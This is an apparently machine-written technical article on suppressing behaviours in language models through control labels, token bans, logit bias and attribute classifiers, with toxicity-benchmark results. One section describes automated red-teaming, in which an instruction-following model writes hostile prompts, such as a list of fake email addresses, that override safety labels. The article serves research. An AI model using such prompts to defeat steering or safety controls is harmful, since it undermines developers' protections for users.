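# Control labels and attribute classifiers in text generation, and whether suppressing a label removes the behaviour

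## How a language model writes and what can be suppressed

Controlled text generation is the area of natural language processing concerned with making a language model write text with or without a chosen property. For example, a publisher may want summaries in a formal register, and a chatbot's operator will usually want it not to insult people. One method, conditional training, uses training texts that developers have marked with control labels. These are special tokens or codes for attributes such as toxic, safe or refusal, and the model learns how text differs from label to label. Another method leaves the language model unchanged and adds an attribute classifier, a second model that estimates the probability that a finished or partial text has a given attribute. Those estimates guide the choice of words as the text is generated. A cruder method is to forbid certain words.

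All of these methods can serve to suppress something unwanted. What they actually suppress depends on how a language model produces text.

### From a text to the next token

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for", where the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program picks one of these, say "all", appends it to the text and runs the model again, which now gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. The loop repeats until the text ends. The program chooses single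 tokens rather than whole sentences, and each choice changes the probabilities for all the later ones.

The probabilities come from raw scores called logits. The network condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers, a vector, and it holds another vector of the same length for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products gives the token's logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities $p$:

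$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Because the exponential is never zero, every token has a nonzero probability, however odd or offensive it would be in context. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is $e^{z_v - z_u}$, so only the differences between logits matter, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

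A decoding method is the rule for picking a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability; Aboulalaâ compares this to a dart landing at random on a line divided into segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. Pure sampling can also draw from the tail of implausible tokens. If these together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model conditions everything it writes afterwards on that mistake. Top-k sampling therefore keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws from those. Top-p sampling, the default in deployed chat systems, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9, so it keeps fewer tokens when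 one continuation is obvious and more when many are plausible.

Beam search compares longer stretches of text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how it keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by one token, scores the results by the sum of their tokens' log-probabilities, and keeps the best. If one candidate for the next token has a probability of 0.6 but its best successor only 0.3, while a rival has 0.4 and a successor at 0.9, greedy decoding chooses the first candidate and produces a pair with probability 0.18, while a beam of two finds the pair with probability 0.36. Given the same input, greedy decoding and beam search return the same output every time, whereas sampling varies it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) connects this difference with the methods' uses, since formal documents call for consistency. Beam search also works well in translation,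 where the input largely determines the output. In open-ended writing it tends towards short, repetitive text, and according to Aboulalaâ conversational systems had largely abandoned it by 2026.

### Bans and penalties

Suppression during decoding changes the logits before the program picks a token. A ban sets a token's probability to zero, in practice by setting its logit to minus infinity. A penalty subtracts a finite amount from the logit, so the token remains possible. In the following example, a model has written "My neighbour is a complete" and, to keep the arithmetic small, has only three tokens to choose from.

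| Next token | Logit | No change | Ban on "bastard" | Penalty of 2 on "bastard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bastard | 2 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.212 |
| fool | 1 | 0.245 | 0.731 | 0.576 |
| stranger | 0 | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0.212 |
| *either insult* | | *0.910* | *0.731* | *0.788* |

Softmax redistributes the probability that "bastard" loses among the other tokens in proportion to what they already had, so "fool" remains about 2.7 times as likely as "stranger" in every column. Under the ban, the model no longer writes the swear word, but it still insults the neighbour 73% of the time, down from 91%. This is an example of substitution, the return of a suppressed behaviour through other words, other labels or no label at all. The logits here are invented, and the same ban would reduce insults much more in a sentence where the next most likely word was harmless.

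The effect of a ban or penalty also depends on the decoding method. Greedy decoding would always write "bastard" without the ban and "fool" with it, and a penalty smaller than 1 would not change the output. Top-k sampling with k set to 2 removes "stranger" from the pool, so banning "bastard" after that step leaves only "fool".

Commercial interfaces offer the same operation under the name of logit bias. OpenAI lets developers assign any token a bias between −100 and 100. A bias of −100 multiplies the token's odds by $e^{-100}$, roughly 4 in $10^{44}$, which in effect bans it. OpenAI's guide gives the example of banning "time" after the words "Once upon a", which requires listing two tokens because "time" with a space in front and "time" without one are separate entries in the vocabulary. The model then continues with "midnight dreary". A second example bans "pot" from a recipe, but the model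 may write "saucepan" instead, so banning the word doesn't necessarily remove boiling from the recipe. To ban a word that consists of several tokens, vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, blocks the word's last token once the earlier ones are already in the text.

### The label, the word, the score and the insult

Developers may try to suppress a control label, an ordinary word, or any continuation that a classifier scores badly.

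If abusive comments in the training data begin with the label "toxic", a developer can leave that label out when the model writes, ban it, or replace it with its opposite. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tried the opposite label. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that is tiny by present standards, on further documents, some of which began with a token for toxic or non-toxic. They then put the non-toxic token before every prompt. The label describes the comment but is not part of it, so a reader need never see it.

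The same researchers also banned every word on a public list of profanity, slurs and swearwords. Such a ban blocks a word regardless of its meaning in context. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) make the standard complaint that a filter that blocks "kill" also blocks a medical text about killing cancer cells.

A classifier can take context into account. In *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023), a second model rates the text so far together with each of the k most probable next tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program multiplies each rating by a constant that sets the strength of the steering, then adds the result to the token's logit. No word is banned outright. "Kill" can get a high rating in an article on cancer and a low one in a threat, provided the classifier can distinguish the two.

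A label, a swear word and a toxicity score are each different from the insult itself. *Social Bias Frames* (2019), a study of what sentences imply about social groups, discusses the remark "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", which most listeners will take to imply that women are the less qualified candidates. The remark is demeaning even though it contains no swear word, has no label unless somebody attached one, and may well get a low toxicity score. *ToxiFrench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting toxic French, has a category called "deceptive benevolence" for hateful propositions expressed in polite, reasonable-sounding language. Conversely, "That was a bloody good lecture" contains a swear word but insults nobody, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the most widely used toxicity classifier scored "I am a gay man" as toxic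 in its developers' own early evaluations.

The relevant measure is therefore the behaviour rate, the share of outputs that show the behaviour, judged from the text itself. Counts of labels, swear words or high scores are different measures, and experiments must test whether each rises and falls with the behaviour rate.

### The standard toxicity test

Nobody can read millions of continuations, so researchers have mostly relied on an automatic score, usually with a test called RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from a corpus of English web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic themselves and 77,000 are not. The scores come from Perspective API, a free online classifier by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which rates a text from 0 to 1. By Jigsaw's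 definition, a comment is toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive others out of the conversation. The test counts a continuation as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher.

The model under test writes 25 continuations of each prompt, of up to 20 tokens each, and two figures sum up the result:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for a prompt, averaged over all prompts.
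- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. GPT-3, with more than a thousand times as many parameters, scored almost the same, at 0.52 and 0.50. On toxic prompts, both models had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75, and the toxicity probability was 0.88 for GPT-2 and 0.87 for GPT-3.

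Both measures describe the worst of 25 draws and are easy to misread as rates. If every continuation had the same independent chance $q$ of scoring as toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 would be $1-(1-q)^{25}$, and a $q$ of only 2.6% would produce GPT-2's 0.48. Surana and colleagues drew a single continuation per prompt from the same small GPT-2 and found that about 4.2% of those from non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5. Their figure comes from a later version of the classifier and a subset of the prompts, but if toxic continuations cluster on certain prompts, the rate should be somewhat higher than 2.6%. A model can thus produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 draws for about half of all prompts, even though only about one continuation in 25 is toxic.

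Gehman and colleagues used the test for an early comparison of all three targets. On non-toxic prompts, the non-toxic label lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.44, and the word ban lowered it to 0.43. PPLM, a method that steers with a classifier by adjusting the network's internal states, lowered it to 0.17, but that figure greatly overstates PPLM's advantage. PPLM was so slow that the researchers drew only 10 continuations per prompt with it, and fewer draws mean fewer chances of a toxic one. With 25 draws, the 0.17 could have been as high as 0.37. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, ran PPLM on a larger GPT-2 with 25 draws and measured 0.518, compared with 0.520 without PPLM.

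RealToxicityPrompts is now a historical benchmark. It was developed for models that only continue a text, and its scorer, Perspective API, will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The classifier's scores have also shifted over the years because Jigsaw retrained it, and Jigsaw published no record of the changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring the prompts with a later version cut the number counted as toxic by 49%. Because of such shifts, Deng and Raffel recomputed the scores of every method in their comparison. Figures from papers published years apart are usually not safe to compare, though those within a single paper usually are. Readers still need to understand the test to follow research from the early 2020s, since so much of it reports these two numbers.

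Gehman and colleagues themselves warned that the score relies on telltale words and can miss subtler bias. A lower score could therefore mean that the model insults people less often, or that it still insults them but uses unlisted words, no label, and sentences that the classifier rates as harmless. Which of these happens when developers suppress a label, a word or a score, and what does it depend on?

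## Control labels learned in training

Gehman and colleagues tried a non-toxic label on GPT-2, and it made the model only slightly less toxic. Later versions of this method, called conditional training, have cut toxicity scores by more than 90%.

An ordinary language model learns $p(x)$, the probability of a text $x$. Conditional training teaches a model $p(x \mid c)$, the probability of a text given a control label $c$. In the simplest version, developers put the label in front of each training text as an extra token, and the network predicts every later token from the label and whatever stands in between:

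$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

Training otherwise works as usual, by raising the probability of the tokens that come next in the training text. To generate text, a developer supplies the label for the kind they want, and the model continues from it.

Bayes' rule shows what a perfectly trained model would do with a label:

$$p(x \mid c) = \frac{p(x)\,p(c \mid x)}{p(c)}$$

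Here $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the labeller, usually a program, gives the text $x$ the label $c$. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of the training texts "safe". Conditioning on that label makes each of those texts 1.25 times as likely as before and reduces the probability of every other text to zero. An insult mislabelled as safe also becomes 1.25 times as likely.

A model without labels has to guess from the context what kind of text it is continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write its prediction as an average over the possible kinds, weighted by how likely each one is. If the training data came from Wikipedia and Reddit, the probability of a next token $v$ after the preceding text $s$ is:

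$$p(v \mid s) = p(\text{Wikipedia} \mid s)\,p(v \mid s, \text{Wikipedia}) + p(\text{Reddit} \mid s)\,p(v \mid s, \text{Reddit})$$

Without a label, a model infers the kind of text from the prompt. A few Reddit-like sentences make it more likely to infer "Reddit" and continue in that style, so whoever writes the prompt controls the attribute. A label states the kind of text directly, so the prediction should no longer depend on that inference. Trained networks only approximate this, and a strong enough context can still outweigh the label.

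### Politeness, provenance and graded scores

English has one word for "you", while German has the familiar "du" and the polite "Sie", so a translator often needs information that the English sentence lacks. In *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) let the user supply this information as a label. They trained the system on 5.58 million pairs of English and German film subtitles. They used grammatical rules to identify 0.48 million of the German sentences as polite and 1.09 million as informal, and added the matching label to the end of the English sentence. In each pass through the data, they left about half of these sentences unlabelled so that the system would also work without a label. They gave about half of the neutral sentences a random label, which taught the system to ignore labels where German needs no form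 of address.

They then translated 2,000 English subtitles that contained a form of "you", and sorted the output with the same rules:

| Label | Neutral | Polite | Informal |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 178 | 351 | 1,471 |
| polite | 208 | 1,728 | 64 |
| informal | 141 | 28 | 1,831 |

In an English-to-German translation system, the polite label changed "Gib mir das Telefon!" to "Geben Sie mir das Telefon!" and left only 64 informal translations. One of these was "You foolish boy", which the system translated as "Du dummer Junge" whatever the label, because the phrase is rare in polite speech. Sennrich and colleagues concluded that such labels are "only soft constraints".

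*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) applied conditional training to a general-purpose model with 1.63 billion parameters and 140 GB of training text. The labels recorded where each text came from, such as Wikipedia, a particular Reddit forum or a collection of product reviews. Given the prompt "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene under the label "Horror", but under "Reviews" it wrote that the knife "does the job well" and added a rating of 4.0. Such labels take almost no work to produce because developers already know their sources, but they don't distinguish a civil Reddit post from an abusive one.

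CTRL's labels were also weak against an opposing context. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) compares CTRL with other methods for making text positive in tone. With neutral prompts, CTRL produced positive continuations 62% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-2 without steering. With prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, CTRL's continuations were positive only 19% of the time.

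Quark uses labels that stand for grades. In the toxicity experiment, a version of GPT-2 continues a large set of prompts, and Perspective API scores the continuations for toxicity. The program sorts them into five equal groups, from most to least toxic, and puts a different label before the texts in each group. The model then trains on all five groups, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original GPT-2. In the next round, the model generates text under the label for the least toxic group, the new texts join the pool, and the program sorts everything again. The final test uses the same label.

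On non-toxic prompts, this lowered the toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.035, again with 25 continuations per prompt. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable another language model finds the text, rose only from 11.3 to 12.5, so the writing stayed fluent. Perspective API provided both the training signal and the final score, but human raters agreed on the direction, judging Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Many comparisons were ties, as expected, because most single continuations by GPT-2 are harmless.

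Lu and colleagues also trained a model on the least toxic group alone. Toxicity probability fell further, from 0.035 to 0.014 on validation prompts, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the variety of two-word sequences fell by nearly half. The researchers suspect the model overfitted to a narrow set of texts. The toxic examples were therefore worth keeping if they were labelled. Lu and colleagues also considered a safeguard in which developers delete the labels for the most toxic groups before releasing a model trained with labels. They expected this to reduce toxic output but not eliminate it.

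SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends graded labels to several attributes of a chatbot's answers, such as quality, humour and helpfulness. In the version described in *HelpSteer* (2023), a 13-billion-parameter model learns from human ratings to predict these attributes on a scale from 0 to 4. It then labels a set of conversations, from which a 70-billion-parameter model learns to answer given the requested values. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that this training does not check whether the answers have those values. SteerLM 2.0 adds a stage in which the model writes several answers to each request and then learns to favour those that better match the requested values. SteerLM can also damage the text. When *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reimplemented it with some changes, the model moved far from its starting point and its perplexity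 became very large.

### A label for invented facts

Invented facts in a sentence are much harder for a program to detect than a German pronoun, which it can identify fairly reliably. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, studied models that turn a table of facts about a person into a sentence. The training sentences came from Wikipedia, and 62% of them contained information missing from the table, so a model that imitates them learns to make things up. Filippova gave each training pair one of five labels according to how much of the sentence was not supported by the table. When generating text, the model was given the label for the least unsupported content.

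She tried two ways of measuring that amount. The first counts words. If $W_y$ is the set of words in the sentence and $W_x$ the set in the table, the score is

$$1 - \frac{|W_y \cap W_x|}{|W_y|}$$

The second score compares two language models, one given the table and one trained only on such sentences. Suppose the sentence calls somebody "a French writer" and the table gives the profession but not the nationality. The model with the table predicts "writer" after "a", so it assigns "French" a lower probability than the model without the table does. The score is the share of tokens that are not the top prediction of the model with the table and to which it assigns a lower probability than the other model does.

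The two scores can disagree completely. One training sentence describes Ozren Nedoklan as a Yugoslav footballer and manager, while the table lists clubs and years as a manager but no occupation or nationality. Counting words gives this sentence a high invention score, but comparing models gives it zero because the clubs imply the occupation.

Human raters judged 200 outputs from each system. Without labels, 51% of the sentences were faithful to the table. With the lowest label, 76% were faithful when the labels came from word counts and 66% when they came from comparing models. The model trained on word counts also covered slightly less of the table, 4.3 facts per sentence instead of 4.5. The model learned a different version of the attribute from each labelling method, although both were meant to mark the same one. About a fifth of the sentences were still not even "mostly faithful". Deleting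 the noisy examples worked poorly, because a model trained on the cleanest 20% of the data omitted much more of the relevant information, though it was a little more precise on an automatic measure.

### Good and bad sentences in pretraining

Quark and SteerLM add labels to models that have already learned from unlabelled text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) instead used labels throughout pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from raw text. They trained models of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens each.

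The experiment had three tasks, each with its own data and scorer. For toxicity, a classifier called Detoxify estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic. For personal information, a detector counted email addresses, phone numbers and similar details in each sentence, as well as names of people, places and organisations. For Python code, a style checker counted violations of PEP8, the language's official style guide, in each line.

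Each sentence or line was then labelled "good" or "bad". On the second and third tasks, a single detection or violation was enough for "bad". The threshold for toxicity was a probability of 0.00056, so a sentence with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic counted as bad. The "bad" label therefore covered many harmless sentences as well as insults.

CTRL attached its main label to a whole stretch of text. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling single segments worked "substantially better", although they give no figures for the comparison. This is plausible because, in a long discussion containing one insult, a single label would mark either hundreds of ordinary sentences as bad or the insult as good, while a label on each sentence would mark only the insult as bad. Segment labels also show the model text that turns from good to bad and back within a document, an advantage that Castillo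 and colleagues emphasise. They were also more practical because Detoxify was trained on short comments and might misjudge long documents.

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with standard pretraining and with four other methods that use the same scores. In the table, $R$ is a segment's score, higher for better text, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that set a method's strength.

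| Method | Treatment of a badly scoring segment |
|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | The model imitates it like any other text |
| Conditional training | The model imitates it after the label "bad" |
| Filtering | Training drops the whole document if its average score is too low, and repeats the remaining documents |
| Unlikelihood | Training lowers the probability $p$ of each of its tokens by maximising $\alpha\log(1-p)$ |
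| Reward-weighted regression | The model imitates it with a smaller weight, $e^{R/\beta}$ |
| Advantage-weighted regression | As above, but the weight depends on how far $R$ exceeds a learned estimate of the score |

The researchers had each model write 4,096 texts of up to 128 tokens without a prompt. The average probability of toxicity that Detoxify assigned to these texts was 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, a reduction of 92%. These averages aren't shares of toxic texts. The score was still falling when training ended. Filtering came closest to conditional training and did best on Python style, but on personal information and code it reduced the model's general ability more than any other method did. Unlikelihood worked well only against toxicity, and the two regression methods improved the scores only slightly.

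Conditional training had little effect on language understanding. After further training on a standard set of language-understanding tasks, the model trained with toxicity labels averaged 71.4 points and its unlabelled counterpart 72.1. Of the models trained on the personal-information data, the labelled one averaged 72.5 and the unlabelled one 72.1. Conditional training did make models worse at solving programming problems, and their texts were somewhat less varied.

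#### Which labels the model may write

The labels appear between sentences in the training text, so the model learns to predict them too. During generation, it could finish a sentence, write "bad" and continue with the kind of text that label marks. Korbak and colleagues start each generated text after the label "good" and prevent the model from writing "bad". For toxicity and personal information, they set the probability of both labels to zero, so only the first sentence has a label. For code, they ban only "bad", so the model may still write "good" before each new line, and a program removes these labels afterwards.

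The researchers had also left 1% of the training sentences unlabelled, which may help the model continue without labels. Their scores measure the combined effect of the starting label and the ban, so it is unclear how much the ban contributed, or whether banning a label would suppress the matching text in general.

#### The same program labels and grades

Korbak and colleagues also used each scorer to evaluate the finished models. This matters little for Python style, where a violation is roughly whatever the checker reports. The detector for personal information counts any place name, so part of the improvement on that task could come from fewer place names. For toxicity, using the same scorer in training and evaluation is a serious weakness. If Detoxify rates a demeaning but polite remark as harmless, the remark gets the label "good" in training, becomes somewhat more likely under that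 label, and then passes the final test. Unlike Filippova and the Quark researchers, Korbak and colleagues report no human ratings, so toxicity may have fallen by less than the score, which fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

#### Hostile prompts

Some users write prompts meant to draw out bad output. To imitate them, Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, write such prompts. In each of ten rounds, the researchers gave InstructGPT four earlier prompts, mostly successful ones, and it wrote 20 new ones. The model under attack answered each prompt 512 times. For conditional training, the researchers put the label "good" before the prompt, and in this test they banned only "bad", whatever the task.

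Average scores for toxicity and personal information after ten rounds of attacks were up to ten times lower with conditional training than with standard pretraining. But scores with conditional training rose from round to round with no clear sign of levelling off, and unlikelihood training resisted the attacks on toxicity far better.

The results for the most successful single prompts are less favourable to conditional training. It still did better on toxicity, where its worst prompt drew replies with an average score of 0.16, compared with 0.96 for the standard model, which was given strings of obscene abuse. On personal information it did worse, with 0.058 detections per character against 0.036 for standard pretraining. The prompt that produced the higher figure was a list of five made-up email addresses, which makes another address a likely continuation. Conditional training also had the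 worse maximum score for code style, 0.71 against 0.41, in response to a crowded line of Python assignments, although the code score includes the prompt itself. In these two cases the context outweighed both the label "good" and the ban on "bad".

#### Labels from the start or only at the end

Adding labels only during finetuning, a shorter training phase after pretraining, would take less compute. Korbak and colleagues took standard models after 50% or 90% of the training data and used labels only for the remainder. On personal information, where lower is better, the final score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the second half and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth. The model with labels throughout was also much harder to attack, taking ten rounds of hostile prompts to reach the score that a finetuned model reached after one.

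Part of this gap may come from how the finetuned models received their labels. Two new tokens entered the vocabulary of a half-trained or nearly finished network, and performance dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens of finetuning, about a third of the shortest run. The researchers themselves attribute the gap to the amount of feedback, and note that large models are slow to forget what they have learned. Even the shortest run, which covered the last tenth of training, was long by the standards of the time, when finetuning typically took less than 2% of the training budget.

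Developers soon used control labels in larger models. Google added them to a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining data, with good results on toxicity according to Korbak and colleagues. *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* (Rallio, 2023) announced open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, trained on documents with descriptive tags. In a toy example, changing the tags could make a chatbot helpful or very unhelpful.

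### Many labels at once

Prompting in plain language then largely displaced control labels, but they have returned in greater numbers. In *Treasure Hunt*, D'souza, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model with 90 control labels, which they call training-time markers. The labels cover 13 categories, including length, language, subject, style and quality. When a text's source didn't show its subject, task or format, another language model assigned the label.

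In training, the labels appear twice, once after the user's request and again before the answer. The researchers randomly removed some or all of the first set but always kept the second, so the model learned to work out suitable labels and write them before answering. Users can supply labels or leave the choice to the model. When the model chose, GPT-4o judged its answers better than those of Google's Gemma2-9B in 37.8% of comparisons, up from 32.1% for a model trained on the same data without labels.

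Control over length is easier to assess because a program can count tokens. On requests that set a length limit, the model without labels broke the limit 36.6% of the time, compared with 24.7% for the labelled model when it had to infer the label from the request. When D'souza and colleagues moved the limit from the request to the label, violations fell to about 1%. The labelled model could evidently follow a length label but often inferred the wrong one, which is a reason to supply the label directly when the attribute matters.

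Other recent projects put labels or similar annotations back into pretraining. In 2025, for example, Maini and colleagues tagged harmful text at a much larger scale than Korbak and colleagues had. *Steerable by Design*, from November 2026, replaces the two labels of the 2023 experiment with 844 drawn from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often describe in words. Castillo and colleagues divide the training text into short segments and record which features are active in each. They use some of the active features as positive labels for the segment and some of the inactive ones as negative labels, which indicate what the segment will not contain.

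The labels now go into a separate part of the network, the encoder, instead of into the text. The encoder processes them and passes the result to the part that generates text, which sends nothing back. A prompt can therefore contradict the labels but can't change them.

That alone wouldn't make the model follow the labels, since it could still rely mostly on the preceding text. Castillo and colleagues state how much there is to gain from a label. Let $H$ stand for uncertainty, $C$ for the preceding text, $F$ for the labels and $Y$ for the next segment:

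$$H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F) = I(Y; F \mid C)$$

The quantity on the right is the information that the labels add to the preceding text. If it is small, training does little to teach the model to use the labels. The researchers therefore splice pieces of text together in training, which makes what comes next harder to predict from the preceding text.

Mancelle-3B, the larger of the two models, has about 3 billion parameters. It was easier to steer than a finetuned version of Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size, and more resistant to prompts designed to cancel the steering. It was about as steerable as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was trained on more than twenty times as much text, and much more resistant to such prompts. A smaller version also beat a conventional model with the same number of parameters and a matching training recipe, so better data alone doesn't explain the advantage.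 When nobody sets the labels, however, Mancelle predicts them from the text so far, and the context again determines what kind of text follows.

Having 844 labels also makes it harder to know which ones to set. Castillo and colleagues used example texts to identify which labels go with a given concept, then tried to find the same labels by matching a one-sentence description of the concept to the labels' descriptions. The match was 0.03 on a scale where 1 means the same combination of labels and 0 means no relation. A learned correction raised it to 0.41 on new concepts. A developer who suppresses the label whose description best fits an unwanted behaviour may therefore suppress the wrong one.

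## Steering with a separate classifier or a contrasting model

Control labels only work in a model trained with them. A developer whose model was trained without labels can leave it unchanged and use a second source of information to help choose each token. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this since 2019, most of them versions of one rule that follows from Bayes' theorem.

### The shared rule

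Let $s$ be the text so far, $v$ a candidate for the next token, and $c$ the attribute that the developer wants. Then:

$$p(v \mid s, c) = \frac{p(v \mid s)\,p(c \mid s, v)}{p(c \mid s)}$$

The language model supplies $p(v \mid s)$. An attribute classifier supplies $p(c \mid s, v)$, the probability that a text beginning with $s$ and $v$ will have the attribute. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it and rescale the products until they sum to one. Most methods also raise the classifier's factor to a power $\omega$, which sets the strength of the steering:

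$$p_\omega(v \mid s, c) \propto p(v \mid s)\,p(c \mid s, v)^{\omega}$$

Suppose a model has written "The referee was" and the developer wants a civil comment. To keep the arithmetic simple, there are only three candidates for the next word.

| Next token | Language model | Classifier: civil | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| useless | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
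| late | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Norwegian | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

At strength 1 the products are 0.05, 0.24 and 0.18, and dividing each by their sum, 0.47, gives the probabilities in the table. "Useless" goes from the most likely word to the least likely. Strength 2 nearly eliminates it, so going higher gains little. But above a strength of about 3.4, "Norwegian" overtakes "late", because the small difference between their scores of 0.9 and 0.8 outweighs the difference in how well the words fit the sentence. If the difference in scores is a classifier error, strong steering amplifies it.

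The rule adds $\omega \log p(c \mid s, v)$ to each token's logit. A score of zero bans the token, and any other score below 1 penalises it by an amount that depends on the context. With $\omega = 1$, the logit of "useless" falls by 2.3 and that of "Norwegian" by only 0.1. Unlike a ban on one insult, a classifier can also penalise the next most likely one, if it recognises both.

The classifier's score has to be a forecast about the finished text. "The referee was late" is perfectly civil, but some comments that begin this way end in abuse, so a good classifier would score it below 1. If all the forecasts were perfect, strength 1 would give the correct result for whole texts as well as for single tokens. Multiplying the rule over all the tokens of a text $x$, each denominator cancels the classifier's factor from the step before:

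$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\,\frac{p(c \mid x_{\le i})}{p(c \mid x_{<i})} = \frac{p(x)\,p(c \mid x)}{p(c)}$$

A perfectly trained control label would also produce the distribution on the right-hand side, so in theory a label and a classifier give the same distribution of texts. At other strengths the terms no longer cancel, and the steered model doesn't follow any simple distribution over whole texts. Sampling exactly from a chosen distribution requires other methods.

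### Forecasting from a partial text

Ordinary classifiers learn from finished texts and may do badly on half a sentence. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) solve this by cutting each labelled training text off after every token and giving every fragment the label of the whole. The classifier thus learns to estimate which label the finished text will have. At each step, the program runs the classifier on the 200 most probable next tokens and multiplies its probabilities by the language model's, following Bayes' rule. Yang and Klein keep the strength at 1, noting that a higher strength is trivial to add but departs from Bayes' rule.

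Rhyming verse shows why lookahead matters. Researchers gave GPT-2 Medium the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, and it had to write a second line that was in iambic pentameter, rhymed and ended a sentence. Three small classifiers each predicted whether the line would meet one of these requirements, and the program added up their log-probabilities. After a line ending in "I fear", the model wrote "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." It could have written "clear" straight after "That's", but adding "pretty" put the rhyme on the tenth syllable, as the meter required.

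A rule-based checker accepted 44% of these lines and none of those by unsteered GPT-2. It accepted 21% of lines from GPT-2 finetuned with control labels for the same three requirements, so the classifiers worked better than the labels here. The checker accepted only 45% of Shakespeare's lines, mostly because it is narrow. The steered text was less fluent, with perplexity rising from 44 to 71.

FUDGE can't guarantee the attribute, because its forecasts are estimates and an acceptable token may lie outside the top 200. Its classifier also needs enough training examples. When Pei, Yang and Klein later trained one on 792 sentences to detect gender stereotypes, it had no measurable effect on the model's choice of pronouns.

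Reward-augmented decoding, or RAD, also rates partial texts, but Deng and Raffel add the rating $\rho_v$ itself to the logit $z_v$ instead of its logarithm, with $\beta$ as the strength:

$$p(v \mid s) \propto e^{z_v + \beta\rho_v}$$

Under this formula, raising the rating from 0.01 to 0.11 has the same effect as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. Under Bayes' rule at strength 1, the first change would multiply the token's weight by 11 and the second by only 1.125. RAD therefore distinguishes less sharply between bad and terrible continuations than Bayes' rule does, and even a rating of zero makes a token less likely without ruling it out.

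The rating comes from a small GPT-2 trained on two million comments with human toxicity ratings. Training compares its prediction after every token with the rating of the finished comment, and an error after the tenth token counts ten times as much as one after the first. This reward model reads only left to right, so it can store its results for the earlier tokens and process only one new token per candidate. Storing these results for 20 or 50 candidates takes up memory, which slows generation.

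RAD works less well when the language model and the reward model split text into different tokens. At a strength of 100 and with 20 candidates per step, it cut GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 0.257 to 0.005. With the same settings, the toxicity probability of LLaMA 65B, which has about 80 times as many parameters, fell only from 0.215 to 0.081. Deng and Raffel suspect this is because the reward model shares GPT-2's tokens but not LLaMA's, so it receives LLaMA's text divided in ways that distort its ratings. Raising the strength to 500 brought LLaMA down to 0.019, but its perplexity rose from 10 to 29 and its texts became less varied.

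### Changing the network's internal state

PPLM, the oldest of these methods, doesn't multiply probabilities at all. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, from which it computes the next prediction. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, change these stored results so that the attribute becomes more likely. If $H$ stands for the stored results and $\Delta H$ for the change, which starts at zero, each update is

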